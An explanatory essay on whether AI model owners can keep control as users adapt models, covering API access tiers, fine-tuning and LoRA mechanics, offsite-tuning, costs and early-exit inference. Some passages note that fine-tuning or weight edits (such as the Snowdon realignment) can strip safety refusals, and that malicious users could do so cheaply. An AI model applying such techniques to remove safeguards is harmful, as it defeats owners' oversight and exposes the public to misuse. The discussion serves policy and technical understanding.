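# Whether model owners can keep control over how users adapt a deployed model

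## What control and adaptation mean, and why they conflict

Most organisations that use a large AI model did not build it. The model owner is the organisation that developed the model or holds the rights to it, and it decides how others may use it. A downstream user is a person or organisation that uses or modifies a model someone else owns. Downstream users often want to adapt the model, which means changing its behaviour to suit their work. Owners usually want control over these changes, which means the power to permit, see, correct and withdraw them.

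Suppose a law firm wants a general model to review contracts the way its own partners would. The model should flag an uncapped indemnity before a misplaced comma, propose the firm's standard replacement clause, and write "must" where other firms write "shall". The firm also must keep its clients' information confidential, and it wants the tool to behave next spring as it does now. The model's owner is happy to sell the firm a contract reviewer but reluctant to allow a version it has never tested to run on machines it cannot inspect, possibly with weaker safeguards than the original.

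The firm's wish is ordinary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists legal drafting among the tasks for which outside developers adapt models. Owners are unlikely to do this work themselves because they lack the capacity and the knowledge of each sector, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*.

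### Weights, layers and logits

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long calculation arranged in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The weights are the learned numbers in that calculation, and they determine what the model does. In training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first and largest round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

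Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, here perhaps a few thousand of the firm's past reviews, and changes its weights. A lighter method leaves the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights (often a type called LoRA). Both methods produce a variant, a version of the model tailored to one user, task or price level.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A fixed formula called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

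$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model is predicting the word after "The supplier", and the logits are 2 for "shall", 1 for "must", 0 for "may" and far lower for every other word. Softmax gives "must" a probability of about 24%. Adding 2 to its logit raises that to about 71%, so the firm gets its house style without changing any weights. Changing a model's behaviour in this way, by adjusting its logits without retraining it, is called model modulation. Another technique, the early exit, adds an output point earlier in the network so that the model can answer before its last layer has run. This saves time but may reduce accuracy.

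How a user can adapt a model depends on where its weights are kept. Many owners keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, a service that runs the model for the user. For example, a firm's software sends a contract to the API and gets a review back. Other owners publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and change such an open-weight model.

### Four powers, and why owners want them

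An owner that runs the model itself has four powers. It can decide who is permitted to use or change the model, and how far. It can see what people do with it. It can correct a fault or tighten a safeguard for every user at once. And it can withdraw a variant, a customer's access or the whole model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists much the same powers for developers of closed models. Developers lose these powers for good once they release the weights. Keeping them by design is called "structured access", a term from the researcher Toby Shevlane. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as offering capabilities through controlled interfaces, so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

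Owners want control partly to make money. An owner that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model needs customers to keep paying for it, and would like to charge some of them more than others. *AI Model Modulation with Logits Redistribution* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) describes an online service that gives free users basic output and premium users full quality. *A Slice or the Whole Pie?* (Tao, 2025) describes a translation tool with a free version for everyday use and a paid one that handles the terminology of commercial and legal documents. Tiers like these work only while the owner decides who gets what, because a firm that holds the weights pays only for computing.

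Safety is another reason for owners to want control. Williams and colleagues distinguish changes that remove a model's safeguards from changes that make it more capable, and either can raise the risk. For example, if an owner has trained its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, further training can undo that refusal. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training, so a law firm that fine-tunes a model only on its contracts could do the same. It is hard to say how much harm modifications have caused so far. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases surprisingly scarce, and suggest this may be partly because it is difficult to trace a harm back to a modification.

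The EU's AI Act requires providers to document their general-purpose models, and also to evaluate and secure those with "systemic risk". A downstream user could disable a safeguard that an owner relies on to meet these duties. It is also contested when a user's changes make the user legally responsible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

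Each of the owner's powers has a drawback for the firm. If the owner can see how the firm uses the model, the firm's confidential contracts are passing through another company's servers. If the owner can correct the model, the firm's reviewer may grade indemnities differently from one week to the next. AISI lists as one benefit of open weights that they offer "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". Customers get that benefit because the owner has lost the powers to correct and withdraw the model. Since the two sides want opposite things on these points, better engineering alone will not remove the whole conflict.

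### A ladder of access

Most arrangements for access to a model fall between a closed service and a free download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and later classifications build on that gradient. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how much of the model's interior an outsider can reach: none (black-box), some (grey-box) or all (white-box). Five levels of access matter for a user who wants to adapt a model.

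| Rung | What the law firm could do | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Put its style guide and sample reviews in the prompt | All four powers |
| Output scores | Also read how probable each wording was, and send close calls to a lawyer | All four over the model, but no view of what the firm does with the scores |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Order a variant based on its past reviews, which stays on the owner's or a provider's servers | All four, over the variant as well, if the owner runs the service |
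| Internal layers | Study or alter what the layers compute, through a special interface | All four while the weights stay on its servers, with a higher risk of copying |
| Full weights | Change anything, on its own machines | The decision to release, and the licence terms; no technical means to see, correct or withdraw |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of a model that customers use by sending requests through an API. Customers can adapt such a model only through what they write in their requests. The owner can log those requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close a customer's account.

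Output scores reveal slightly more. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some hosting services and APIs return the top logits or log-probabilities with each answer, though the cut-off differs between providers and may be as low as five tokens. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) examined commercial services, including OpenAI's and Google Cloud Vision, and treated as realistic a service that returns probabilities but withholds raw logits to reduce the risk of model theft. Withholding logits protects the model less than it may seem to, because the logarithm of a probability equals the logit minus a constant that all tokens share, which preserves the order of the logits and the gaps between them. Returning only the top five tokens withholds much more. Owners have reason for concern, since Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that outsiders can infer details of a model's size and architecture from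 its log-probabilities.

With hosted fine-tuning, the user orders training through a service and never receives the weights. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has run such a service for years, and its decision in 2026 to wind the service down shows the owner's powers to permit and withdraw adaptation. On May 7 it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to create new fine-tuning jobs. Existing variants will run until OpenAI retires the model they are based on. For GPT-4.1, it has given three months' notice of retirement on January 14, 2027. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer asked whether the money and computing spent on a variant would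 then be wasted. A law firm that lost its variant this way would have to adapt another model or give up its house style.

The clearest case for the fourth rung comes from safety testing. Charnock and colleagues describe how outside evaluators can examine a model's internal workings through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Accounts that expire automatically and a record of every operation would let the owner still withdraw access and see how it is used. They also warn that such deep access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, in the extreme case the weights. Most evaluators get much less access, often only black-box access.

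The ladder ranks access by how much of the model it exposes, not by how much the user can change. Hosted fine-tuning can alter a model a great deal, yet it sits one rung below reading the layers, which alters nothing. Charnock and colleagues group log-probabilities, limited views of the layers and fine-tuning on custom data in their grey-box class.

Owners have the least control over open-weight models. AISI found in mid-2026 tests that GLM-5.2 was the most capable of these at cyber tasks. The firm could run such a model in its own server room and fine-tune it on privileged documents without telling anyone. The owner can publish a repaired version but cannot make the firm install it. Hosting sites can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that this is a real obstacle to casual misusers but a weak one to determined misusers, because copies persist elsewhere.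 Some researchers hope to regain part of the lost control with usage locks, which are changes to the weights meant to make some use or capability depend on a secret key.

### The argument for one adjustable model

Wang and colleagues, who presented their work at the ACM Web Conference in 2025, start from the same conflict. They call what owners want "controllability" and what users want "adaptability", and they argue that the usual techniques fail both sides. In numbered form, the argument runs:

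1. Fine-tuning needs data and resources. The user must have training data and must pay for retraining or further optimisation. In one passage Wang and colleagues ask for more: access to the *original* training data, the material from which the owner first built the model.
2. Early exits need a change to the model's architecture. People with limited access to the model may be unable to make that change, and it complicates integration and maintenance.
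3. Both techniques can produce many tailored versions, and across a large user base these cost too much to maintain, because someone must keep them consistent and carry every update over to each of them.
4. So one adjustable model, which needs neither retraining nor a new architecture, should replace the many versions.

Premises 1 and 2 are about making a variant, and premise 3 is about keeping many. A reader who thinks fine-tuning has become cheap could still accept the conclusion because of premise 3. Premise 2 matters less for a firm like the one above, whose complaint is about style and judgement, since early exits mainly trade accuracy for speed.

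The adjustable model that Wang and colleagues propose uses model modulation, which lets the owner lower the quality of the output for a free tier, or lets the user shift the model's attention, for instance towards pedestrians in a driving system. Tao similarly argues for a single model with adjustable performance, because training and storing a separate model for each group of users is expensive. Under this proposal, the law firm and all the owner's other customers would share one set of weights and differ only in their settings, so the owner would have only one model to repair.

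## Fine-tuning: what access it needs and what it costs

Wang and colleagues assume that fine-tuning needs data and resources. How serious an obstacle this is depends on whose data and which resources it needs. Both are easier to judge after following a single training step.

### One training step

Suppose one of the law firm's past reviews contains a clause beginning "The supplier must", and the firm uses it as a training example. After "The supplier", the correct next word in this example is "must". With the same logits as in the earlier example, the model gives probabilities of about 67% to "shall", 24% to "must" and 9% to "may".

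The training program first measures how wrong the model was. The usual measure, the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

$$L = -\ln p_{\text{must}} = -\ln 0.245 \approx 1.41$$

A model that was certain of "must" would have a loss of zero.

The program then computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Testing billions of weights one by one would be impractical, so the program works backwards through the layers from the output, using each layer's result to compute the result for the layer before it. At the logits, the gradient is the model's probability minus the correct probability, which gives +0.67 for "shall", −0.76 for "must" and +0.09 for "may". A last-layer weight that feeds the logit for "must" has a gradient of −0.76 times the signal it multiplies. If that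 signal is 0.5, the gradient is −0.38.

Finally, the program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

Here $g$ is the weight's gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight above rises by 0.038, and "must" becomes a little more likely next time. Real runs use much smaller learning rates, average the gradient over a batch of examples, and repeat the step many times.

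The calculation used the firm's example and the model's current weights, but not the text on which the owner first trained the model. Somebody has to run the whole model forwards and backwards, because the gradient is calculated back through its layers.

### The original training data

Fine-tuning a model does not require the data it was originally trained on. For example, Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency and the legal database Westlaw, built a model called Thomson by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chen, Parker and colleagues acknowledge in *Thomson* that they had no control over the data behind Qwen. Their training still raised its average score on legal benchmarks from 73.3% to 78.4%.

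Original training data does help prevent forgetting. The loss above does not reward the model for staying good at arithmetic or French, and each step changes weights that those skills may also depend on. Thomson Reuters ran into this problem when it began with fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. Its models improved at the target tasks but got worse at others, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), which draws on a conversation with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron.

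*How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, which found that the main thing a model loses in specialised fine-tuning is its ability to follow instructions. This loss would hurt a law firm in particular, because a contract-review model that learns to grade indemnities like a partner could become worse at following the firm's style guide.

The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing general material in with the new examples so that the loss also rises when old skills decay. An owner can replay its original training data, but an outsider needs a substitute. For one stage of Thomson's training, Chen and colleagues mixed 200 billion tokens in three roughly equal parts: Thomson Reuters' own documents, synthetic text generated from those documents, and general replay data from DatologyAI, a data-curation company. The replay data consisted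 of web text, mathematics, code, multilingual text and a few instruction-style examples. In preliminary experiments, replacing publicly available replay data with DatologyAI's raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 points and scores on a medical reading test by 7.2.

The substitute did not prevent all forgetting. Chen and colleagues name coding as the only domain in which Thomson fell slightly behind its base model, from 43.9% to 39.9%, but in their results factuality also fell from 76.2% to 73.7% and a robustness benchmark from 66.7% to 60.3%. Instruction following rose from 85.6% to 91.4%. Alibaba might have lost less because it could have replayed the original data, but Thomson Reuters still improved the model without it.

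An owner can also sell the benefit of its data without handing over the whole collection. *Amazon Nova Forge*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a service that gives customers early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Customers choose a stage of training and blend their own data with Amazon's curated data at that stage, to reduce the risk that the model loses what it learned earlier.

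Withholding the training data gives an owner that publishes its model's weights little protection against unwanted changes. Snowdon, which came before Thomson, is a version of Qwen from a laboratory that Thomson Reuters runs jointly with Imperial College London. The researchers wanted to change how Qwen handled politically contested topics. They compared the model's internal signals on prompts that triggered the unwanted behaviour with its signals on neutral prompts, and edited the weights to weaken the difference. They then trained the model to prefer answers that matched a publicly written set of principles. Its score on a 0-to-100 scale for this kind of realignment rose by roughly 75 points, while general capability stayed within a point of where it started and refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points. Many people would welcome this change, but someone with other aims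 could use much the same tools.

### LoRA and the size of a change

Chen and colleagues updated all of Thomson's weights. LoRA learns only a small correction to a model's weights. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter adds 131,072, about 0.8% of the original. Their product is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which is why one can add it to $W$, but it can shift the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. That is probably plenty for a house style. It is less obviously enough for a whole body of case law.

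Training usually starts with $B$ set to zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Each step then changes only $A$ and $B$. This saves memory, because the program must store a gradient and some running averages for each number it trains, and LoRA trains very few. LoRA still needs the original weights, because the forward and backward passes both go through $W$.

LoRA therefore saves much less memory than the 0.8% figure suggests. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, measured both methods on GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights. Full fine-tuning took 39.9 gigabytes of memory, while LoRA took 17.1 and ran about twice as fast. They estimate that just holding and running GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes 350 gigabytes. The user has only a small file to keep with LoRA, but someone still needs a machine with enough memory for the whole model.

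### Training without holding the weights

That someone need not be the user. Tinker is a training service from Thinking Machines Lab, the company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions that a customer's program can call over the internet, and they correspond closely to the training step above:

- `forward_backward` runs examples through the model and computes the gradient.
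- `optim_step` uses the gradient to update the weights.
- `sample` generates text from the current version, so that the customer can check progress or score the answers and train on the scores.
- `save_state` saves the state of the training, so that the customer can return to it.

The customer writes the loop that calls these functions and chooses the examples, the loss and any rewards. Thinking Machines Lab runs the chips and stores the checkpoints. For example, the law firm could write a loss that penalizes missing an uncapped indemnity ten times as heavily as missing a comma, without having a copy of the model.

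The firm would have to send its examples to Tinker's machines, because those machines compute the gradient. Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers own their content and promises never to train on it. It also offers encryption, access controls and private network connections. A firm with strict confidentiality duties would have to decide whether a contractual promise is enough.

Many of the models on Tinker are open-weight, so a customer with enough hardware could download them and do without the service. Inkling 2 Small, one of the company's own models, was briefly an exception. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on November 5 that customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker while its weights stayed closed. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Until the weights were released, customers could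 not copy the model they were training, and the owner could still see, correct or withdraw whatever they made. Amazon (2026) included Inkling 2 Small among the open-weight models in its comparisons when it announced its own model, Ergo, on December 1.

Fine-tuning therefore requires access to a calculation, which the owner can perform for the user. This weakens the premise considerably, though the user still depends on an owner or provider willing to offer the service.

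### Offsite-tuning

Some users cannot let their data leave the building, and many owners will not let their weights leave theirs. Xiao and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2023. They call the part that the user trains an "adapter", but it consists of a few of the model's own layers, with no added weights, so "outer layers" is a clearer name here. The method has four steps:

1. The owner divides the model into its outer layers (in the language experiments, the first two and the last two) and everything in between.
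2. The owner makes a cheap stand-in for the middle by dropping most of its layers at even intervals. For GPT2-XL, 44 middle layers became 16. If it can afford to, the owner also trains the stand-in to imitate the full middle.
3. The user receives the outer layers and the stand-in, and trains only the outer layers on its private data. The gradient passes through the stand-in and is only roughly right, which turns out to be good enough to learn from.
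4. The user sends the trained outer layers back, and the owner plugs them into the full model.

For this to be worthwhile, the reassembled model should beat the original and come close to ordinary fine-tuning. It should also clearly beat the stand-in after training. If it does not, the user already has what it needs and can walk away without paying the owner. The results for GPT2-XL, in per cent correct, were mixed on this last point:

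| Test | Original model | Stand-in after training | Reassembled model | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 23.0 | 24.0 | 28.2 | 30.0 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 1.5 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 26.4 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 33.0 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 43.2 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 83.2 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 92.5 |

The reassembled model beat the original on all four tests, even though the user never had the middle of the model, but it fell well short of full fine-tuning on WebQuestions. On three of the four tests, the stand-in came within about a point of the reassembled model. Xiao and colleagues describe a consistent gap that protects the owner, but a gap of half a point might not reassure an owner.

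This difficulty is part of the design, because a stand-in that resembles the real middle more closely gives better gradients but is also more useful to keep. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of step 2's optional training, which teaches the stand-in to imitate the full middle. They used perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). For GPT2-XL, the training improved the reassembled model from 19.69 to 14.94 and the stand-in from 30.48 to 17.64, so the gap that protects the owner shrank from about 10.8 to 2.7.

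The method reduced the load on the user's machine. Combined with LoRA, it was 6.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL and used 5.6 times less memory. But a user who could get the full weights would probably choose LoRA, and the combination was about 3.1 times as fast as LoRA alone and used about 2.4 times less memory.

The experiments used old, small models. The largest language model had 7.1 billion weights, and Thomson's base model has more than fifty times as many. Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to run full fine-tuning on the models above 6 billion weights, so they could not measure the shortfall at that size. They also note that for a model like GPT-3, a stand-in with about a third of the middle layers would still be huge. And they had not ruled out that someone could reconstruct the full model or the user's data from what the two sides exchange.

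Offsite-tuning would keep a law firm's past reviews on its own machines during training, but the finished variant runs on the owner's machines, so the firm would have to send every new contract there for review. Xiao and colleagues leave that problem to other methods. The owner can test the reassembled model and refuse to run it, but cannot inspect the examples used to train it. The owner also has to send the user part of the model and trust that this part is not worth stealing, whereas Tinker users send their data to the provider and have to trust the provider with it.

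### What the bills include

The computing for a narrow job can be very cheap. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), Tinker charges $1.50 per million tokens to train Inkling 2 Small on texts of ordinary length. Suppose the law firm has 3,000 past reviews, each about 10,000 tokens long including its contract. Training on them three times would use 90 million tokens and cost $135. If a lawyer spent ten minutes checking that each review is a good example, the checking would take 500 hours and cost $100,000 at $200 an hour. These figures are illustrative, but checking would still cost more than computing even if both totals were off by several times.

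Thinking Machines Lab has published an example in which an AI did the preparatory work too. According to 智东西, Inkling 2 Small had twelve hours and a budget of $500 in Tinker fees to fine-tune a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, to forecast things such as the weather and visits to Wikipedia pages. It wrote its own evaluation, prepared the data, and found and fixed a mistake in how it was generating forecasts. It tried reinforcement learning, but the forecasts became overconfident, so it went back to training on examples. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. Fine-tuning reduced the small model's error by about 15% on data from later months that it had not trained on.

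The $426 did not include engineers' pay during the run because none was needed, but it also excluded the cost of designing the task, which a data company called Proximal did. Forecasting is a convenient case because events later show whether a prediction, such as rain, was correct. A contract review has no such outcome to check against, so someone with legal judgement has to assess it. AI agents may well take over much of the engineering in fine-tuning, and the $426 run is decent evidence that they have begun to. The run is weaker evidence that the cost of expert judgement will fall as fast.

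Nova Forge is in a different price range. Amazon gave no price when it launched the service in December 2025 but told CNBC it would cost $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025). CNBC's report, republished by Newsio, adds that help from Amazon's engineers costs extra and that customers who use the service to refine open-weight models must supply their own data and computing power. Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head scientist for artificial general intelligence, told CNBC that Reddit had used Nova Forge to build a content-moderation model that outperformed large commercial ones.

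The $100,000 price may no longer be current. AWS refers customers to its console for the price, and *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company was retiring most of the Nova family to concentrate on a single new model. Amazon released Ergo with open weights, saying customers had told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI".

Thomson Reuters has given the fullest accounts of a large project. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run of the larger Thomson model cost less than $450,000 for three weeks' use of the chips. They estimate that the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, computing, payments to legal and other experts, and partnerships with vendors. Most of this went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. Lorica, reporting Hron's figures, says the core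 team had roughly 30 scientists and engineers and the project took two years.

Computing was more than 1% of the cost, because the $40 million also includes the computing for all the earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues never had more than 368 chips. If the final run used all of them, keeping them busy for the full two years at the same rate would have cost about $16 million, or 40% of the total. That is a rough upper limit, so most of the money went on other things. Computing's true share is probably a good deal lower, since a research team rarely keeps its largest cluster busy for two years.

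The $40 million leaves out much of what made Thomson possible. Lorica points out that the company already had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, decades of curated records and several trillion tokens of text. Kardos-Nyheim, a senior director in the company's research team, says partner-level lawyers worked full-time for months writing out what a correct answer to a hard legal question must contain, and qualified lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers. Even experts often disagree, so the team also had to keep measuring how far its lawyers agreed. "The compute is not the binding constraint," he writes. He is selling a product whose main advantage is its data and experts, but the published costs support his claim. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* similarly says that companies training models from scratch find it harder to choose and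 mix the data than to run the training.

Thomson Reuters spent $40 million on its own model, Thomson, but the model handles only 5 to 10% of the AI workload in CoCounsel, the company's assistant for professionals. Hron told Lorica that Thomson mainly analyses documents in bulk there, for example the contracts of a company that is up for sale. CoCounsel sends other work to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others, so Thomson Reuters still depends on other model owners for most of the assistant's AI workload.

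Few users need anything on that scale, and some need no training because they can put the relevant documents in the prompt. But this approach has limits. Lorica describes C3 AI, a business software company whose internal programming system appears in no public training data. When C3 only retrieved the relevant documentation for the model, the model passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Agents and tools raised leading models' pass rate to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. C3 now trains its own models for this work.

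The premise therefore holds in a narrower form than Wang and colleagues gave it. Fine-tuning needs the user's own examples, someone who can run the full model, and people who can judge the results. Judging the results is usually the expensive part, and model modulation would still require it, since a firm that adjusts logits also has to find out whether its contract reviews have improved.

An owner that publishes its model's weights cannot count on the cost of fine-tuning to deter the people it worries about most. Careful users pay for data, evaluation and expert time to improve a model without breaking it, but these expenses can be skipped by careless users and by malicious ones who only want to remove a safeguard.

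## Early exits: stopping a model before its last layer

Wang and colleagues' second premise is that early exits require a change to the model's architecture. This premise matters mainly to owners and users who want faster or cheaper answers, because an early exit trades accuracy for speed. Unlike fine-tuning, it cannot train a model to grade an indemnity the way the firm's partners do.

### Heads and thresholds

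To create an exit, an engineer attaches a small output head to a middle layer. The head turns that layer's working state into logits and then probabilities, and the program compares the highest probability with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the head sits at layer 16 of 32. If the head gives "shall" a probability of 0.95, the model writes "shall" and skips the remaining layers. If the highest probability is only 0.6, the program discards the guess and runs the remaining layers.

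If 60% of requests leave at layer 16, the average request uses

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 32 = 22.4$$

layers, a saving of 30% before the cost of the heads. That cost can be large in a small model, because a head has to score every token in the vocabulary. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this scoring takes about as much computation as five layers, according to Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. At that rate, a full run in the example would cost 37 layers' worth of work. The 40% of requests that go on would pay for scoring twice, so the average would be 29.4 and the saving about 21%.

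The threshold works only if the model tends to be more confident when its answer is right. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that models are often overconfident in wrong answers at early layers, so its experiments allowed exits only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) traces early exits to 2016, when BranchyNet and a similar design added them to image-recognition networks. Around 2020, researchers brought the technique to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

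### Apparate

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *Apparate*, a system that adds exits to a finished model and manages them without help from the model's developer. They wanted to shorten waiting times. Services usually process requests in batches, which uses chips efficiently but makes each request slower.

Apparate maps the model's operations to find points that all the data must pass through. Many networks are built from blocks that add their input back to their output, so a head inside a block would receive only part of the data. Apparate places heads between blocks instead. Each head is typically a copy of the model's final layer, preceded by a step that shrinks the data to fit. The original weights stay frozen, and the heads are trained to match the original model's outputs, so no labeled examples are needed. Training the heads takes a few minutes on one chip.

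Checking accuracy afterwards is harder, because if a request stops at layer 16, there is no full-model answer to compare with. Apparate therefore releases the early answer at once but still runs the request through the remaining layers. It compares the two answers over the last 16 requests and retunes the thresholds if agreement drops below a set limit (99% in the main experiments). The tuning starts with no exits allowed, then loosens one head at a time, choosing the change that saves the most time relative to the accuracy lost, until any further loosening would break the limit. This takes about 12 milliseconds, against 3 seconds for an exhaustive search. After every 128 requests, Apparate also checks whether each head saves more time than it adds, and removes or moves those that do not.

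Median response times fell by 40.5–91.5% for image classification and by 10.0–24.2% for text classification. For text generation, the median time per token fell by 22.6–77.9%. The gains were larger for images partly because consecutive video frames look alike, so thresholds that worked on recent frames still work. Previous early-exit designs with fixed thresholds lost up to 23.9 points of accuracy in the same tests.

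Apparate reduces waiting time but not computing, because every request still runs through every layer. The owner gives up the 30% saving in the worked example in return for a continuous check on the early exits. However, users receive wrong answers before the check catches them.

### Why text generation is harder

A classifier gives one answer per request, but a language model generates hundreds of tokens that depend on one another. At each layer, the model stores numbers called keys and values for every token, and it uses them to process later tokens at the same layer. Suppose the model stops at layer 16 for "shall" but runs all 32 layers for the next word, "indemnify". It has no keys and values for "shall" at layers 17 to 32, so at those layers it processes "indemnify" without that part of the context.

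Shen and Zou compared the earlier remedies and found a drawback in each. A program can run the skipped layers later, when a token needs them, but this loses much of the time saved. Estimating the missing values from the state at layer 16 is quicker but less accurate. Making later tokens ignore the missing values damages the output more, and forbidding any token to use more layers than the one before it rules out many exits. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that filling in the missing values can cancel all the savings as the output grows.

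Shen and Zou's method, River-LLM, keeps a compressed copy of the model's layers, with each weight stored in only 4 bits. A token that leaves the original layers early goes through the compressed versions of the remaining ones. These run 2.4 times as fast and store their own keys and values in the usual place, so the stored keys and values have no gaps. The method needs no training. On four models with up to 8 billion weights, it made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, generation was 1.78 times as fast, but the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 78.2% to 74.4%.

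River-LLM replaces layers with ones that need less computation and skips none, so the obvious alternative is to compress the whole model without adding exits. With the compression method in Shen and Zou's main tests, that alternative scored only 69.8% on the same test. With a second method it scored 76.2%, against 77.3% for River-LLM at almost the same speed, and a gain of about one point is a weak reason to build exits.

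Early exits save less time when a server handles requests in batches. Much of the time in generation goes on reading weights from memory, and if even one request in a batch needs the deep layers, the server has to read all of their weights. With 16 requests at a time and the 60% exit rate from the example, every request would leave early in only 0.03% of steps. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, hold back the tokens that need to go deeper and run them together every few steps. This more than doubled the speed of a 70-billion-weight model, but the test simulated the exits, with 90% of tokens leaving a quarter of the way through. They acknowledge that in today's early-exit models, tokens can leave that often only at a large loss in quality. When half the tokens left early in a Llama 2 model trained for exits, its GSM8K score fell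 from 26.4% to 21.6%.

Newer models may also have fewer layers to spare. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) gave their program advance information about how closely each middle layer matched the last one, which no real system would have. Even so, the six models they tested could skip only 0 to 7.3% of their layers before losing more than about five points of accuracy. Better training seems to spread useful work over more of the layers, and instruction tuning shifts more of it to the later ones. Models with more than 20 billion weights could skip somewhat more. The study mostly covers models without specially trained heads, so it understates what an owner could achieve by training them.

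Kaplan did train heads, and his results look much better token by token, but many of the final answers were wrong. On arithmetic problems, a small model could produce 96% of its tokens by stopping halfway through its layers, and nine in ten of those early tokens were ones the full model might plausibly have chosen. But three models that each answered sixty problems correctly at full depth got only 10 to 28 right with early exits, since one wrong digit can make a whole calculation wrong. Contract review has the same problem, because most words in a review could vary harmlessly but the figure for a liability cap could not.

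### Who can add an exit

The premise is literally true, because an early exit needs a part that the original model lacks. How much of an obstacle that is depends on who wants to add it.

An owner can easily add early exits to a model. Apparate's heads take minutes to train, though better ones can take far more training. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, trained exits for two Llama models on 31.5 billion tokens. In both cases the original weights stayed frozen, so the full model remained available. Wang and colleagues are more convincing when they say that exits complicate integration and maintenance, as the problems with stored values and batches show.

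A user who holds the weights can add exits too. Kaplan's procedure needs about sixty typical prompts and no labelled data. A single head fitted to prose, code and document extraction did about as well on each as a head fitted to it alone, so the model's publisher could supply one head for everybody. Tailoring the threshold to the task helped much more than tailoring the head. When extracting facts from documents, the task closest to the law firm's, the model wrote 30% of its tokens early with one threshold cautious enough for all kinds of text, and 67% with a threshold set for that task. Customers could therefore share one model and differ only in their thresholds, which also weakens the claim that early exits multiply versions.

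A user with only an API cannot add an exit, because fitting the head requires reading the model's internal states and using it requires stopping the calculation partway. Both happen on the owner's machines. The obstacle for this user is lack of access, much as it was with fine-tuning.

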